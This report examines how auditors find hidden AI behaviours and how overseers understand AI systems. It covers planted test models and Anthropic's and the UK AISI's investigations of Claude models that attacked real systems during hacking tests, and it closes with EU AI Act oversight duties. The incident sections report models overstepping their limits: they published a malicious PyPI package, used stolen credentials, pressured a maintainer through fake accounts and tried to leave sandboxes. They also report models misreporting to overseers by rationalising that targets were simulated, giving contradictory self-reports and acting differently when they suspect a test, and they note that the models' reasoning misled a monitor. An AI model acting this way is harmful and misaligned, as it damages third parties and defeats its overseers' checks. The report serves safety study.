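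Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find, because narrow training may damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models with a gentler method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The paper recommends checking that test models can still converse and reason normally, and moving their weights part of the way back to the original:

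new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Here *q* lies between 0 and 1. A lower *q* keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour.

Some test models may barely show the behaviour that auditors are supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama, so this finding doesn't directly undermine them. But an auditor's failure is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the target model misbehaves reliably.

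The best evidence on natural behaviours comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which used an automated investigator to find odd answers to prompts, mostly from real users, and test their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

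The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations could help another model predict which edits would change an answer. None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. According to the paper, this is because a planted quirk often appears in activations as a subject unrelated to the prompt, while the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. One tool's output included such a link in only 0.6 per cent of cases where an edit changed the answer.

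This is a serious problem for claims based on planted behaviours, but the test covers only part of an auditor's work. The predictor had to judge a proposed cause, whereas an auditor often needs help thinking of one. The researchers also barred tools that alter activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which ones future models will resemble. *Would this change your answer?* defends tests with known answers on the grounds that auditors most need these tools where nothing else can check the result, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Success on questions with known answers would be a reason to trust a tool in such cases, and failure would be a warning.

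### What access to the design adds

Questioning alone can reveal what a model does, and that was enough in the saboteur audit because the sabotage was itself the fault. Questioning is less effective for finding out why a model behaves as it does. Team 4 had some operational understanding of its model, a list of odd habits, but could not say what the habits had in common. Team 3 could, because its access to the training data gave it design understanding of the training process. With that explanation, a team could predict behaviours it had not yet observed.

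Training data helps auditors only if the cause is visible in it and they have some idea of what to search for, which they usually get by questioning the model first. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would be useful on real pretraining data. Some causes lie in the rewards rather than the texts, as with ChatGPT's goblins, so auditors of a commercial model would also need the reward records.

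Access to internals has so far been most useful for suggesting what to ask. This works when an auditor can spot a hidden subject in the activations, turn it into a specific hypothesis and test that on the model's behaviour. There is still little evidence that access to internals adds much beyond well-designed questioning. An auditor with limited time should probably start with a wide range of prompts and the training records, and turn to internals when those have been exhausted or when the question is about something the model doesn't write down.

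Access to the surrounding software also helps auditors make tests look like real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how hard it is to tell test conversations from real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. Most test conversations were evidently still recognisable. Even a perfectly realistic audit covers only the situations its designers think to include, and Anthropic's pre-release audits did not prevent Claude models from later attacking real systems.

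## Investigating why Claude models attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The company has published two explanations. The first, published on 30 July, relied mainly on what the models had written while they worked. Anthropic withdrew that explanation six weeks later, after experimenting on the recorded runs.

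### The explanation in July

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

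Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which models attacked real systems. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked and took user data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5, a model Anthropic deployed in June, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system while looking for the flag, and stopped once it recognised that the system was real.

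Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and in an alignment failure the model itself doesn't act as its developers intend. Mythos 5 and the research model had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic thought they believed it. The belief seemed reasonable because the prompts had ruled out internet access and such exercises often contain realistic targets.

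The repair depended on why the models had attacked. If they had attacked only because they were misinformed, a sealed test environment and an accurate prompt would be enough. If they would have attacked anyway, Anthropic also had to change the models.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). It also disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

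### What the written reasoning showed

Anthropic's investigators began with the chain of thought. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. Around the 80th, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. One reason was that it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the sites' security certificates, which were genuine. Another was that the date was 2026, which was correct.

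The model described a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27 per cent it didn't mention whether they were real or simulated. The investigators then showed each result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real.

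This comparison is slightly unfair to the model in the incident, because nobody had asked it the question at each step. But even if we leave out the cases where it didn't address the matter, it called the evidence real less than 2 per cent of the time. A better defence is that the copies lacked the context, which included a prompt ruling out internet access. Somebody who starts out nearly certain of a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind:

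odds of real, after = odds of real, before × (probability of the evidence if real / probability if simulated)

A model that starts 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation puts the odds of a real system at 1 to 99. If each new sign is twice as likely on a real system, seven independent signs raise those odds to 128 to 99, a probability of about 56 per cent. The signs were not independent, because an elaborate simulation would produce many of them together, so a sensible observer would change its estimate more slowly. Still, Mythos 5 had hundreds of signs and hardly changed its estimate. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

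Models don't always write down what influences them, so the chain of thought is incomplete, and it can also mislead readers. Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring, in which a language model reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake, much the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

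However, hiding the reasoning from monitors would not work in every case. The same monitor caught the research model's attack, probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

### Questions to a paused model

The investigators also cut the transcript off at chosen points, added a question from a human and let the model answer. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

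The evidence pointed the other way throughout, so the decline is hard to explain as honest reassessment. The share also jumped back to about 40 per cent after the second compaction, when software replaced the long record with a summary so that the model could keep working. This suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own work had influenced its answers, although compaction changes many things at once.

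The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and 27 per cent of those it was told would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and claimed certainty that everything was simulated in 56 per cent of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it gave a 5 per cent chance that the target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

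Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may instead have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75 per cent of its answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the investigators asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model may have known this all along, or the question may have led it to work this out. The difference matters to an investigator trying to establish what the model knew at the time, though it may not matter to a supervisor who wants to stop an attack.

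### Resampling as a what-if test

If the July explanation was right and Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its surroundings were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic's investigators tested this by resampling, which means they restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, usually after editing what it had just seen, and measured how often it still took the action in question. For longer replays, another Claude model made up the results of Mythos 5's actions.

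| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system, just before it committed to the upload | Said the target might be real: 88%, up from 11%. Acted outside the test environment: about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Continued by the original route: 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, immediately before the action | Stopped: 90% |
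| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped: 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against it: 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it: 23%, mostly by reading only |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying the system was real | Stopped: 100%, up from 5.5% |

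The signs of reality changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. In one replay it wrote that the site looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The plain statement stopped the original plan, but in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

The reminder told the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without it, the model never stopped in these replays. The model stopped 55 per cent of the time when one turn of its own work came between the reminder and the action, and 45 per cent of the time when two turns did. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it.

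These are operational what-if questions in De Jong and De Haro's scheme, because the model stays the same and only the conditions of use change. Someone overseeing Mythos 5 on a long task would learn from the answers to state limits explicitly and repeat them just before a risky step, rather than rely on the model to draw the right conclusion from hints. For Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real, the supervisor would need to make clear that the attack was unauthorised. These lessons don't require knowing how either model works inside, and reading the chain of thought had not revealed them.

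Resampling also weakened one of the more reassuring findings from July, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped on its own. When the investigators restarted the research model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But the chances may well be correlated, in which case a model that doesn't stop early might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

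The research model stopped much more readily when investigators changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this change, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Adding a working exit is an easy repair to the surrounding software, although Mythos 5 might have used it less because its target never disappeared.

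In an edited transcript, an inserted line may look out of place, and invented results can't perfectly imitate a live system. The model also starts with a long record of its own earlier conduct, so some of the misbehaviour in a replay may just continue that conduct. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate, partly because language models did most of the grading.

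### Descriptions of the model's activations

This evidence did not settle whether Mythos 5 had recognized, without saying so, that the internet was real. To investigate, the researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one copy of a model describes activations in words and another reconstructs them from the description. An NLA produces a paragraph to read instead of a list of features to label, but the paragraph sometimes contains fabricated details.

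Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. At one point the model wrote about a simulated checkout page while the NLA described a real one. A simpler tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6 per cent of positions where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

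Interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often an NLA describes a simulated page as real. The pages were also real, so the description might reflect realistic details on the page rather than the model's judgement of them. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that the model was less certain than it sounded.

The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation. In 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly described something like building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its situation was harmless, and it would probably have continued afterwards, so the NLA may only have described the text. The research model provided a better comparison. The same kind of description appeared in 10 of the 210 answers where that model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway,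 and the investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model chose to stop. Ten cases are too few to establish whether the model was rationalising.

Interpretability therefore added some support for a conclusion that resampling had already made likely, but it didn't reveal the mechanism behind the biased reasoning or give Anthropic a way to remove it.

### The search for a cause in training

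Anthropic also examined how it had trained Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, for example when a model justified breaking a rule by saying the tests wouldn't check it. Such reasoning fell from 3.4 per cent of training episodes early on to 2.0 per cent late in training, whereas it would be expected to rise if the rewards were directly reinforcing it.

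A closer match to the incident appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because a website was only simulated. These episodes came mostly from computer tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model used a colleague's payment card on the grounds that it was working in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. The model was right that the websites were simulated, but training of this kind may have encouraged it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

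The best evidence concerns Anthropic's decision to leave out training tasks designed to teach Mythos 5 appropriate limits. In such a task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with some early tasks of this kind and one without. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake.

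In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of the model from the middle of its training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in 12 scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midpoint version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained on the wider range of tasks about 2.8.

This experiment tests design understanding because it changes the training and measures the effect on behaviour. OpenAI did not report doing this for ChatGPT's flattery. The extra tasks reduced biased reasoning, which suggests a way to repair the fault, but the result doesn't show where the bias came from or why Mythos 5 had more of it than neighbouring models. The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from 12 scenarios that Anthropic had chosen because they brought out the fault.

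### An audit that had not covered the case

Anthropic's pre-release audit had found a milder form of this misconduct but gave no warning that it could become this severe. According to *claude fable 5*, a copy of the system card in which Anthropic reported its tests, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. The card also said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals suggested it was aware of crossing a line.

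Anthropic had never tested Claude models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The company has since added one to its standard audit and plans others that run for thousands of turns. It expects other gaps in its testing to remain.

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the company that made the models. In September, it signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR received access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

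### The UK institute's replays

On 28 July, the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

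Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. The false statement in Anthropic's prompts therefore can't explain this case, yet Mythos 5 again described the people it was targeting as simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in October with simulated tools and no internet connection. They restarted the model from a compaction summary written just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not one of the task's authorised targets. In some replays the model continued its task for up to 50 turns, and in others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer.

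After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. These counts include replays in which the model prepared, attempted or completed an attack, so they don't mean that it would have finished every attack.

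This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single plain statement always stopped the original plan, but the position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its statement immediately before the model's next move, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that was further back in the context with every turn. If position is the reason, a limit mentioned only in a summary is a poor safeguard on long tasks, where models regularly work from such summaries.

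Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave in the replays for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such a file in their projects. Mythos 5 used this argument in 90 per cent of its answers. Every invalid argument they found favoured a simulation, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause of this bias.

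As its attack proceeded, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, judge the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime. Opus 5 judged that this evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of one in only a single run. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but say their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the training.

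Five more of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Newer models in simulated incidents

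Replaying another model's transcript is a poor way to judge a new model, because the new model is continuing behaviour it might never have started. Anthropic and AISI therefore also ran models in new simulated exercises. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. In separate exercises, it counted attempts to leave a sandbox. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider across 100 scenarios.

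| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted to leave sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

Mythos 5 stands out more clearly than any general trend across the models. The older Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21 per cent of Anthropic's runs, a lower rate than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70 per cent.

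The two organisations' rates for the same model also differ widely, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including some that come well before an attack is complete. Its automated auditor also tries to provoke misconduct, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

The models in AISI's figures had different reasons for not completing attacks. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the main reason given in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, it was that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier.

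### Tests that the model may recognise

A low rate of misbehavior in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. The test can understate the real rate if the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual. It can also overstate the rate if the model thinks its surroundings are fake and behaves worse because it sees no victim.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of AISI's scenarios. When the researchers asked afterwards, it identified alignment testing as the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether those models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

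A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Then

rate when unsuspecting = rate in all runs / (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test)

If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of all runs, but never in the 90 per cent where it suspects a test, its rate in the remaining runs is 20 per cent. Even a perfect score can mislead. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would rule out a true rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model had suspected a test in 270 of them, the other 30 would rule out only rates above about 10 per cent when it does not suspect a test. The evidence could be weaker still, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

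High attack rates are harder to interpret when a model believes it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. It was correct, so its 32 per cent rate of attempted attacks may overstate how often it would attack a real target. Similarly, in Anthropic's hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that their environment was simulated.

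Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Models also say this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in both incidents, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. A model that does harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it can recognise reality, and Mythos 5 could do that much better when it had no task to finish.

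## What the EU AI Act requires overseers to understand

Anthropic's investigators could restart a model, edit its transcript and inspect its activations. The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk systems, but most overseers will have little more than the system's output, its manual and a way to stop it. The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

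Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. The haemorrhage detector would probably count as a medical device. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. ChatGPT and Claude Code are usually not high-risk when people use them for ordinary conversation or programming, so these oversight duties would not have covered OpenAI's goblins or Anthropic's server faults.

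### What applies now

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

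Older systems get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model, and the high-risk rules will apply only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that installs a detector in 2027 might therefore use it for years without any duty under the Act to appoint an overseer.

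For now, the Act's only general duty to help staff understand AI is Article 4, which covers AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to deploy AI sensibly and recognise its risks. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what people already know and the setting in which they use the system. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. A company could now probably comply with training that leaves its staff unable to answer most what-if questions about the system they use.

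### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The Act doesn't oblige the overseers themselves to understand anything. The table pairs each of these abilities with a question about the haemorrhage detector that a radiologist who has the ability should be able to answer.

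| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What-if question |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand relevant capacities and limitations, and detect and address anomalies | What if the hospital bought a different scanner? |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | What if the tool had not flagged this scan? Would I have read it in the same way? |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | What if the same score came from a group of patients in which bleeds are rare? |
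| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What if I ignored this flag and the tool was right? |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | What if I switched the tool off during a night shift? |

These are nearly all operational questions. A short list of warnings, such as the one about calcium deposits, would do much to meet the first clause, though the effect of a new scanner shows up only over many cases. Since most overseers can't alter the system, "addressing" an anomaly must in practice mean giving the output less weight, stopping the system or reporting the problem, rather than repairing it. With a language model, overseers may not even be able to detect anomalies, because people who have seen some of its answers are poor at predicting where it will fail.

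The clause on automation bias concerns the overseer more than the machine, so it does not fit neatly into any of De Jong and De Haro's three kinds of understanding. It requires only that overseers be aware of the bias, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Article 14 also lets providers build in measures like those that helped in the apartment-price experiments. For example, a provider could hide the detector's score until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

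Interpreting an output correctly can require knowledge that the provider doesn't have. To judge a sepsis alert, for instance, a nurse needs to know how common sepsis is on the ward. The clause also mentions "interpretation tools", which might include explanations of individual outputs. Overseers need to use such explanations carefully, because GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

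To override an output, the overseer needs independent grounds for thinking it wrong, which for a radiologist means being able to read the scan. The overseer can reverse an output only until someone acts on it irrevocably. The last clause, on stopping the system, depends more on design. A radiologist who switches off the detector can easily learn that urgent scans will no longer move up the queue, and needs to know this. But if an AI agent is halfway through reorganising a database, stopping it could do more damage than letting it finish. Working out how to halt it safely requires knowing how the system makes its changes, so the provider has to do this in advance.

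### Where the Act puts design understanding

Providers must draw up technical documentation before they put a high-risk system on the market. Under Annex IV of the Act, this must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, where the training data came from and how the developers tested it. The documentation is meant to let national authorities and certification bodies check compliance, and deployers have no general right to see it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

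This documentation covers the training process and the surrounding software quite well. It doesn't have to explain the computation a model has learned, and nobody could fully explain that computation for a large model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and gives this as a reason for the law. The Act therefore requires design understanding mostly where engineers can realistically have it.

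Overseers get a small selection of this knowledge through the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its output and use it appropriately, and must come with clear and comprehensive instructions. These must describe the oversight measures and cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. Giving overseers only a selection is sensible in light of Kieras and Bovair's experiment, in which a few well-chosen facts about the mechanism were enough. The weakness is that the provider chooses the facts. For example, a hospital that relied on Epic's own figures for its sepsis alarm would have overestimated the alarm's performance.

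According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure it suits the intended purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Old logs would help an overseer show that a system has got worse, which Claude's users found hard to prove in 2025.

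The article does not define "competence" further. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the authority to stop a system but not whether that person would know when to stop it.

### Who judges fitness for purpose

The Act's main functional concept is the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and most other duties refer to it. Under Article 9, for example, the provider must identify the risks of using the system as intended, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics that suit its purpose. The provider must also consider how much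 technical knowledge it can expect the deployer to have.

A deployer knows its own patients, staff and applicants better than the provider does, but only some deployers have to make a comparable assessment. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users in credit and insurance. The requirement applies to most of the purposes in Annex III. Before first use, these deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what the risks are, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong.

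This takes functional understanding, but the assessment concerns harm to people's rights. It does not require deployers to compare the system with what people would do without it, which was the comparison that mattered most in the medical cases. A deployer could therefore complete the whole assessment for a system that performs worse than the method it replaces.

### A chatbot that starts to rank applicants

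Suppose in 2028 a private company introduces a chatbot to answer employees' questions about leave and expenses. This is not a high-risk use. The personnel department then prompts the chatbot to score 500 job applications and shortlist the best 20. The model's weights haven't changed, but sorting CVs for recruitment is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use.

Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, lists creating an agent to sift CVs as an example. A company that does this has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, even if a recruiter approves the shortlist. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't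 change the system's purpose or the field in which it operates.

| Person | Question they must be able to answer | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Head of personnel | What if we used another tool, or no ranking at all? Who would gain and who would lose? | Functional |
| The company's engineers | What if we changed the prompt, or the supplier replaced the model? | Design |
| Recruiter who oversees the ranking | What if a CV has an unusual layout, or a gap for parental leave? | Operational |
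| Original supplier | Where is the chatbot known to fail, and what did its tests cover? | Design |

The engineers can't answer their questions from the prompt alone. The Omnibus therefore lists what the original supplier must provide where relevant: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The supplier doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company is then legally required to document a system whose design it may have no way to learn about. Its only safe options would be to drop the idea or buy a tool made for recruitment.

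The recruiter has a different difficulty. Someone who sees only the shortlist can strike out a weak candidate but can't rescue a good one from the other 480. Suppose the chatbot has wrongly rejected ten of those. If the recruiter reads 50 of the rejected applications at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is

1 − (430/480 × 429/479 × … × 421/471) ≈ 67%

So even a fairly generous check would miss the problem in one in three hiring rounds. A recruiter who finds one case may take it for an isolated mistake. Someone has to collect results over several rounds to see whether, for instance, the chatbot marks down people who took parental leave.

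As a private employer, the company would not normally have to carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment. The functional judgement would depend on the risk management it must do as the new provider, which it will not do if it has not noticed its change of role. If it had put the recruitment version into service before 2 December 2027 and not changed the design afterwards, the high-risk rules would not apply.

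### How much understanding is enough

Article 14 specifies how well an overseer must understand a system only through the words "properly" and "appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, to later guidelines. The drafts are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

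Technical standards could be more specific, and the law presumes that a provider who follows an official harmonised standard complies with the matching requirement. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard, on quality management. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, identifies the relevant draft as prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA offers practical recommendations in the meantime. Companies that want to train overseers before the standard is published have to decide for themselves what depth of understanding will satisfy a regulator.

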